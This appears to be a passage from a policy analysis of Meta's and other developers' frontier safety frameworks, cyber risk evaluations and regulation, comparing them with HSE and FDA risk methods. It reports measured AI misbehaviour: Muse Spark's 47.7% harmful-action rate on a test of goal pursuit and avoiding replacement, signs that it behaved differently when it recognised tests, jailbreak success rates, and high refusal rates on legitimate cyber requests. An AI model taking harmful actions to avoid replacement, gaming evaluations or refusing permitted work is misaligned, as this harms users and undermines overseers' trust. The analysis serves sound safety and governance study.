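
The wording is looser for development. In its table of thresholds, Meta allows work on a critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". On its own, that wording could let Meta consider benefits when it decides what is acceptable. But the text below the table requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and if that text takes precedence, the ceiling covers development too. Section 4.3 gives some support to the looser reading, since Meta writes there of preserving benefits while keeping "an appropriate level of risk".

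The rules on protecting model weights more clearly allow for commercial interests. For a critical-risk model, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to high-risk models, so its promise is more heavily qualified for the most dangerous models. A safeguard that would delay a profitable product might not count as commercially practicable, although the framework doesn't say how much cost is too much.

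Meta also notes that final deployment decisions may consider "additional factors" beyond those in the framework. The note appears in the row for models with moderate or lower risk, so it should not allow Meta to deploy a model that is still above the ceiling. It could make the rule stricter by letting Meta hold back a model that is safe enough but offers too little benefit. But section 4.3 already covers benefits, so on a literal reading they are not an additional factor.

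A ceiling also depends on what a company accepts as evidence that a model is below it. Meta's example criteria for biology require safe responses to 80% of ordinary requests, but to only 40% of requests that use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. At that rate, someone who made three independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.4³). Meta offers these figures as an illustration, may demand more of a riskier model, and has other defences such as monitoring. Muse Spark 1.1, a later model, refused 96.8% of requests that used such tricks with its safeguards on, but a model that refused far fewer could still meet the published criteria.

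The example limits for loss of control raise a similar doubt. One is for Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions to pursue a goal or avoid replacement. Meta allows a rate of up to 50% for models that have passed certain capability checkpoints. Muse Spark, which Meta announced the day after the framework's date, scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Readers can't tell whether Meta chose 50% based on the danger or because its own model was already below it. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%, so Meta could now set a far lower limit.

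Judging by its text, version 2 passes the bounded test for releases in the three risk areas it covers, more clearly than any of the other three frameworks. It passes only in part for development, because of the conflict over "acceptable levels".

### A duty to compare attackers with defenders

Meta's 2025 framework listed among its catastrophic outcomes the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model that helped defenders patch quickly enough might not have met that description, so its defensive use could have lowered its rating. In version 2 Meta removed the phrase and added a separate provision for defenders that applies after a model has reached a threshold. This is better because the rating now reflects how dangerous the capability is, and the benefit to defenders is studied separately.

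Meta tests cyber skills in two stages. It starts with simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences. A model that solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each, is provisionally rated high. Meta cannot then release it in the planned form before finishing harder tests. Breaking into a realistic network of several machines without setting off an alarm can confirm the rating, as can a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

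For a model that reaches its "operational threshold on dual-use capabilities", Meta promises to:

- study rigorously how the capability affects attackers compared with defenders, given the motivation, funding and skill each side has in practice;
- consider forms of release that give defenders better access, such as supplying major software companies, widely used open-source projects and security services;
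- test the model again with the safeguards available for the planned release, including classifiers, usage limits and identity checks.

The attention to funding and skill is sensible because defenders gain little from finding flaws they have no time to fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice, which is a reason to repeat the study for later models.

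But Meta doesn't specify how to measure the relative effect, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose attackers attempt 150 units of damage a year and defenders prevent 50, so the public loses 100. A new model lets attackers attempt 30% more damage (195 units) and lets defenders prevent 50% more (75 units). Defenders have gained more in percentage terms, which would support releasing the model, but the public's losses have risen to 120 units, which would count against it.

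Meta also doesn't say how the result would affect its decisions. If attackers gain more, the framework doesn't require Meta to withhold the model or add safeguards beyond those the ceiling already requires. If defenders gain more, Meta could treat this as a reduction in risk, which might bring the model under the ceiling, or as a benefit, which would not. Meta sets no deadline for the study, doesn't assign it to anyone and doesn't promise to publish it. The framework only requires Meta to "consider" access for defenders.

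It is also unclear when the duty begins, because the "operational threshold" could mean either the 75% score on simple challenges or the high rating that can follow from the harder ones. Muse Spark solved 79% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, within ten attempts, so it must have passed 75% in at least one category. The duty therefore already applied to it in April 2026 under the first reading, but only from July under the second.

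### The Muse reports

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under version 2. Meta rated its chemical and biological risk high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. It rated the cyber risk moderate even without safeguards, because Muse Spark was well behind its competitors and completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines.

In its report on the model, Meta counts help for defenders as a reduction in cyber risk (R), not as a separate benefit (B). It assigns the same tests to help for defenders and help for attackers, including finding known flaws in real software and breaking into networks. These tests measure the model's skill, but not which side would gain more from it. Meta's framework mentions AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for security fixes written by AI, as one of the company's efforts to help defenders, but the report's list of cyber tests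 doesn't include it. However, Meta based the rating solely on the model's limited abilities and claimed no credit for defensive use.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) is a better test of the promise. Meta was opening the model to outside developers and could not rule out a high cyber rating before safeguards, so it adopted that rating as a precaution. The duty to compare attackers with defenders therefore applied on either reading of the threshold. The preparedness assessment includes neither that comparison nor an assessment of the model's benefits. Meta describes automated discovery of flaws as "one of the largest defensive opportunities" as well as one of the most dangerous capabilities, but does not pursue the point. It gave a small set of outside users access to the model before the launch, but does not describe them as defenders.

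A study might well have supported the release. Muse Spark 1.1 built working attacks for only 5 of 869 known flaws within two hours, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark was much better at reproducing flaws than at exploiting them, which is a useful combination for a defender. Meta therefore had some of the evidence it needed, which makes the omission harder to understand.

Meta did measure how much its safeguards hinder defenders. With all its safeguards on, Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refused 11.7% of legitimate cyber requests in ordinary conversation, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5. It was also far harder to misuse. A general-purpose attack on its safeguards worked 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5. Meta calls the loss of helpfulness the main trade-off and is working to reduce it.

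These figures could be the basis of the method that section 4.3 lacks. Suppose that, of 10,000 cyber requests, 9,900 are legitimate and 100 use that attack. Muse Spark 1.1 would refuse about 1,158 legitimate requests and answer 3 malicious ones. GPT-5.5 would refuse 129 and answer 39. Meta's stricter safeguards would therefore refuse about 28 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one they stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile if the malicious requests could shut down a hospital, but not if they would produce little that criminals couldn't find elsewhere. Meta could publish such an estimate with real proportions and state how many legitimate requests it is willing to refuse.

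Meta had accepted an even larger loss in April. The default version of its Meta AI assistant, which uses Muse Spark, refused 30.3% of legitimate cyber requests in conversation, while the model without the assistant's added defences refused 11.0%. Few security professionals would rely on a consumer assistant for such work, so the practical loss may have been small. For biology, Meta wrote that it might explore giving researchers access to the blocked capabilities, with different levels for verified users. In its framework, Meta sees many potential benefits in such access but again promises no particular programme.

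The reports do better on risk. Meta publishes its scores beside its competitors' and discloses unwelcome results. For example, outside testers at Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model they had seen. Meta's follow-up found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. However, Meta uses outside experts only where it thinks them appropriate, and its own executives decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. It therefore only partly passes the checkable test on risk. The reports contain nothing on benefits that a reader could check. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the reports, promises risk assessments, test results, reasons for decisions and remaining limitations, but does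 not promise an account of benefits.

Meta has released several models since Muse Spark. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that a version with longer reasoning and several cooperating agents kept the same risk ratings as the original. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In October, Meta released two models for agents, which its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes as the company's most capable yet. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers their protections. The Muse Wonder models seem likely to be at least as good at hacking as Muse Spark 1.1. If they are, Meta should publish the same comparison of attackers and defenders for them.

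### Open release as a benefit

For years Meta stressed openness more than any other benefit. It released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and in 2025 it wrote that it intended to continue. It argued that open models let outsiders assess the models' abilities, which builds trust and improves the science of testing. Meta makes this argument in its section on transparency, not in the benefits assessment, and it never weighs the benefit of openness against the risk of a particular release.

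In version 2 Meta keeps the argument but drops the stated intention. It now lists research papers and preparedness reports alongside weights as ways to be transparent. Muse Spark is closed, which Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team* calls a departure from the Llama strategy. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the Muse family will include new open models. *Life After Llama* describes concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama's open weights. Meta's argument about transparency leaves out the benefit these developers lose when a model is closed, which is being able to build on its weights.

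The main objection to counting openness as a benefit is that a company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and Meta can't monitor or ban people who run a copy on their own computers. Another objection is that outsiders can learn a good deal about a model without having a copy of it, as Apollo Research did with Muse Spark.

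Supporters of open release can reply that access through the developer lasts only as long as the developer allows it. Independent researchers can study an open model's internals without asking permission, and a hospital or a small software project can run one on its own machines without sending anyone its confidential code. Supporters can also point to Meta's biology results, where an open model was already about as capable as Muse Spark. This argument is the weakest, because it leads to the "risk creep" described earlier. The others are strong for models that are not dangerous.

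Meta's ceiling already settles much of this dispute because it also applies to open releases, for which Meta has to assume an attacker who can retrain the model. A model rated high that depends on refusals and monitoring to reduce its risk would probably exceed the ceiling if its weights were released, however much researchers might learn from it. Smaller or less capable models could still stay under it. Meta could not use its assessment of Muse Spark to justify releasing that model's weights, because it assumed that users would not have them and did not test malicious retraining. Meta has promised to update a preparedness report promptly when a move from closed to open release materially changes the risk. That update would be a natural place to explain what the public would gain from having the weights rather than only the closed model.

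## What laws require, and how other regulators weigh benefit against risk

California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to show that a model's benefits justify its risks, and New York's law closely follows California's. British safety regulators and American drug regulators have methods for weighing benefits against risks. Comparing the companies' frameworks with these methods shows what the frameworks lack, although AI models differ from factories and drugs in ways that limit the comparison.

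### California: a penalty for breaking one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and review the results before they release a model or use it extensively in-house. They do not have to state how much risk they will accept.

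Benefits appear only in the legislature's opening findings, which mention medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science and recommend balancing the technology's benefits against material risks. A company may therefore weigh benefits in its framework by any method, or ignore them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model at each step appears to fall outside it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent this kind of misuse by vetting the users of their cyber models.

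The definition also leaves out information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as sources. A company therefore can't discount a risk merely because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. This gives the law a fixed baseline, which helps prevent risk creep.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties, so the publicity may deter companies more than the fine. The law is easiest to enforce when a company's promises are definite. Anthropic could violate it by leaving the risk-benefit determination out of a Risk Report, but probably wouldn't violate it by including a weak determination. Outsiders can't tell whether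 Meta has broken its promise to compare the effects on attackers and defenders, because the promise has no deadline and Meta doesn't have to publish the result. Companies that want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to make vague promises.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers a claim that defenders' patches have made a release safer, provided the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but not a claim that the model will speed up medical research, which isn't about risk. Whether a company counts defensive use as lower risk (R) or as a benefit (B) therefore affects whether it can be penalised for exaggerating it.

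When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish the intended uses, any general restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement in them. Giving a model to third parties mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, but giving it to security teams for their own work apparently does. If so, the developer should publish this information when the first defenders get the model. Google DeepMind's delay in listing a model card for Gemini 4 Carbon shows why the timing matters, though it doesn't prove a breach, because the law accepts other kinds of document and applies only above its computing threshold.

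A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, including a change that loosens a rule to allow the release of a useful model.

### New York: similar duties, with a rule-making agency

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As in California, they will presumably be free to include benefits in it or leave them out.

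Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment.

The more important difference for how companies weigh benefits may be that New York's Department of Financial Services can make and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad, whereas SB 53 gives no agency a general power to make rules about frameworks. If the department's authority extends to what frameworks contain, it could require companies to explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable and how much weight they give to benefits.

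### The EU: proceed only if the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter requires much more than California does on accepting risk. A signatory must describe and justify how it will decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the main risks, which include cyber offence, it must define measurable tiers of capability, with at least one tier above its current model.

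The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests understated its abilities, or attackers get around the safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

Benefits are not part of this test. The Code's preamble encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing a model's value to biomedicine, but this concerns the choice of safeguard. A company could still consider benefits when it defines "acceptable", although it would then have to justify its criteria.

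Under the Code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable can't proceed on the grounds that the benefits are larger. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination therefore cannot satisfy the Code on its own. Google's exception for open weights, which sets no limit on the risk that benefits can outweigh, is also hard to reconcile with the Code unless Google separately finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI's compliance document fits more easily because it includes its own test of acceptable risk.

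The Code does allow for defensive use as a safeguard. Its examples include limiting early access to vetted users and giving others tools to reduce risks that stem from the model. A company could therefore count defenders' fixes, but only those that stop attacks the model would make possible, because other attacks don't stem from it.

A signatory must give its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, without redactions except where national security law requires them. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. The company has to publish only summaries, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where they are necessary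 to assess or reduce systemic risks.

At least once a year, the company must assess whether it has followed its own framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Departing from the Code isn't automatically an offence, since a company may comply with the Act in other ways. Meta has to comply in another way because it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

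The AI Office needs enough experts to question what companies send it. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and raising pay to compete for technical talent.

### Which parts of a benefits claim become checkable

A company might claim that its new model will help defenders, that its safeguards won't hinder them, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. California and the EU would expose different parts of that claim to scrutiny.

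| Part of the claim | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model, and for what | The company publishes intended uses and general restrictions | The AI Office sees expected uses and the differences between versions |
| Defenders' fixes make the release less dangerous | The ban on misleading statements applies if the risk meets the law's definition | The AI Office sees the argument if the company relies on it |
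| Safeguards leave the model useful to defenders | No duty to measure this | No duty to measure this |
| The model has large benefits elsewhere, such as in medicine | No duty to show this | No duty to show this |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | The company must make this finding only if its own framework promises one | This is not a ground for proceeding |

The second row has the most legal force. If a company counts defensive benefits as a reduction in risk, California law requires it to be truthful about them, and European law requires it to show its reasoning to the AI Office. Neither law requires the most important evidence, which is how many fixes people have installed.

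### Britain's limit of tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets an upper limit on the risk that an activity may impose on any one person. The limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. A risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups and normally needs no further reduction. Between the upper limit and 1 in a million, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

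This resembles a decision rule that combines a risk ceiling with balancing, but the benefit weighed under ALARP is the extra safety that a further measure would provide, not the value of what the factory makes. A factory's risk limit therefore does not rise with its profits.

For a cyber-capable model, a further measure might be a stricter classifier. Suppose it would prevent 2 units of damage from attacks but impose a burden of 5 units, including the legitimate work it blocks. It would fail an ordinary balancing test, but ALARP would require it if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the gain, because 5 is less than three times 2. Favouring safety like this is reasonable if the burden is financial. But if the 5 units are damage from attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model's help, the classifier leaves the public 3 units worse off. A regulator using ALARP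 for such a model would have to subtract lost protection from the safety gain before comparing that gain with the remaining burden.

The limits for individuals are also a poor fit. In a country of 60 million people, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death for everyone would mean 6,000 deaths a year. The HSE's separate limit for large accidents would suit a cyberattack better. Under that limit, the risk from an industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. California uses a similar number of deaths in its threshold for a catastrophe, but sets no probability to go with it.

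No developer could show from experience that its model meets such a limit, because it would take about 15,000 years of use without a disaster to support the claim with 95% confidence. Developers would have to rely on modelling and expert judgement instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers both less reliable than data from past incidents.

Regulators don't agree on how to treat rare disasters. Koessler and her colleagues cite two limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 per year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Dutch nuclear regulators lower the permitted probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Under that rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is much worse than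 a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths, although the expected loss is the same. A company that simply subtracts expected risk from expected benefit treats the two risks as equal.

### The FDA's benefit-risk assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the value of the product itself. Its reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the medical condition, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. They record evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, then write an overall conclusion about benefit and risk. The method is mostly qualitative and sets no general ceiling on risk, but readers can see which judgement led to the decision.

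Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows what kind of information goes in the table. Its makers suspended sales in 2005 after some patients developed a rare, often fatal brain infection, and the FDA allowed it back in 2006 with restricted access. The FDA had not yet adopted the table, so the entries below arrange the facts of the case under the table's headings.

| Heading | Natalizumab | A cyber-capable model |
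|---|---|---|
| Condition | A disabling disease, often with repeated relapses | Unpatched flaws, and the damage attackers already do through them |
| Current options | Other drugs that did not work well enough for some patients | The tools and models that defenders already have |
| Benefit | About two-thirds fewer relapses than with a placebo | Attacks prevented beyond what existing tools would prevent |
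| Risk and risk management | A brain infection in roughly 1 in 1,000 patients in early studies; only registered doctors, pharmacies and patients may use the drug | Help for attackers, theft of access and misbehaviour by the model; vetting, classifiers and monitoring |
| Overall conclusion | Return to the market under restrictions | General release, restricted access or no release, with reasons |

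A table like this would improve on anything the four companies have published about benefits. Under "Benefit", Anthropic could list the flaws that defenders have used Claude to find, but it would have to list the number of fixes installed as an uncertainty. Under "Current options", each company would have to show what its model adds beyond what competitors' models already offer.

The most important difference from the FDA's practice is that the company would assess its own product, whereas the FDA reaches its own conclusion from the evidence a drug maker submits. The FDA also has better evidence, since researchers can give one group of patients a drug and another a placebo and compare the results. Nobody can observe the same year of cyberattacks with and without a new model. A company could compare how quickly similar organisations fix flaws with and without access to the model, but that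 would measure only part of the benefit and none of the harm.

AI misuse also differs from a drug's side effects because attackers adapt. A safeguard that withstood every test can fail repeatedly once one person finds a way around it and shares the method, so the risk entry for a model could be accurate on the day of release and badly wrong a week later. Regulators can stop sales of a drug when new evidence appears, and a company can likewise withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights it has released.

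Adding up benefits and risks can hide who gains and who loses. A patient who takes natalizumab bears the risk and receives the benefit, and can refuse the drug. But suppose early access to a cyber-capable model lets a bank prevent 12 units of damage, while attackers use the model to do 4 units of damage to small clinics outside the early-access programme. The total improves by 8 units, but the clinics are worse off and had no say. The HSE's limit for individuals protects each person however much others gain, though it covers only the risk of death. A company could do something similar by estimating the effect on the least protected organisations separately and offering them help before a general release.

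### Should benefits move a risk threshold?

Koessler and her colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that benefits should always count when someone sets the threshold, so an activity with greater benefits can have a higher limit. They attribute to the HSE, among others, the common advice to ignore benefits when a risk is above the limit. They interpret this advice as applying only when someone uses the threshold to make a decision.

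There is a good case for this distinction. Every limit short of a complete ban allows some risk, and allowing any risk is hard to defend without considering the benefits. When US nuclear regulators set their safety goals, for example, they compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it has a valuable model ready to release.

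However, Koessler and colleagues also weaken the distinction. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A company might then find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but leave it unchanged because the capability has substantial benefits. Benefits would then influence the decision even after the company had set its risk limit. Koessler and colleagues want this flexibility mainly because risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. That is a fair reason, but benefit estimates are no more reliable. One of their suggestions would limit the danger. When a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

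Setting a risk limit according to benefits also requires a way to measure them. Maritime regulators borrowed the ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, a safe industry with good statistics, and used company revenue to measure the benefits. If the ratio were $1 billion for each death, an industry with revenue of $50 billion would be allowed up to 50 deaths a year. For AI, Koessler and her colleagues object that revenue may leave out many benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances. Using revenue would also give a company a higher risk limit for charging more, and would treat a free tool for volunteer programmers as almost worthless.

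*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical of weighing costs and benefits for frontier AI. It mentions Meta's benefits assessment and Anthropic's weighing of risks and benefits, but describes the method as poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical, uncertainty is high, and many harms and public benefits are hard to measure. It treats the choice of a better method as an open problem. One candidate is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on a single best estimate.

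The two methods can favour different releases. Suppose a general release gains 12 units if the safeguards hold and loses 30 if they fail, while restricted access gains 6 if they hold and loses 2 if they fail. If the chance of failure is 10%, general release has the higher expected value, 7.8 against 5.2. If the chance is 20%, restricted access has the higher value, 4.4 against 3.6. A company that can't tell 10% from 20% has little reason to trust either ranking, but it can see that restricted access does tolerably well in both cases. Choosing on that basis still counts benefits and prevents an optimistic forecast from deciding the release by itself, but its weakness is that the company chooses which scenarios to test.

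Ziosi and her colleagues also describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This is close to the argument that help for defenders makes up for help to attackers. The principle would improve on the defender's window as OpenAI has presented it, because the company would have to demonstrate the reduction rather than predict it, but it would still allow the bank's gain to offset the clinics' loss.

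A company can't apply any of these principles consistently without deciding how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework, evidently Google DeepMind's judging by the wording the paper quotes, a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The paper recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, because the company will be working with some limit even if it doesn't write one down.

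Koessler and her colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, because companies don't bear all of the harm themselves and have less legitimacy to decide for everyone else. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration has set the limit. The probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. California and the EU have so far let AI companies set the limit for their models and decide how much, if at all, to allow for benefits.
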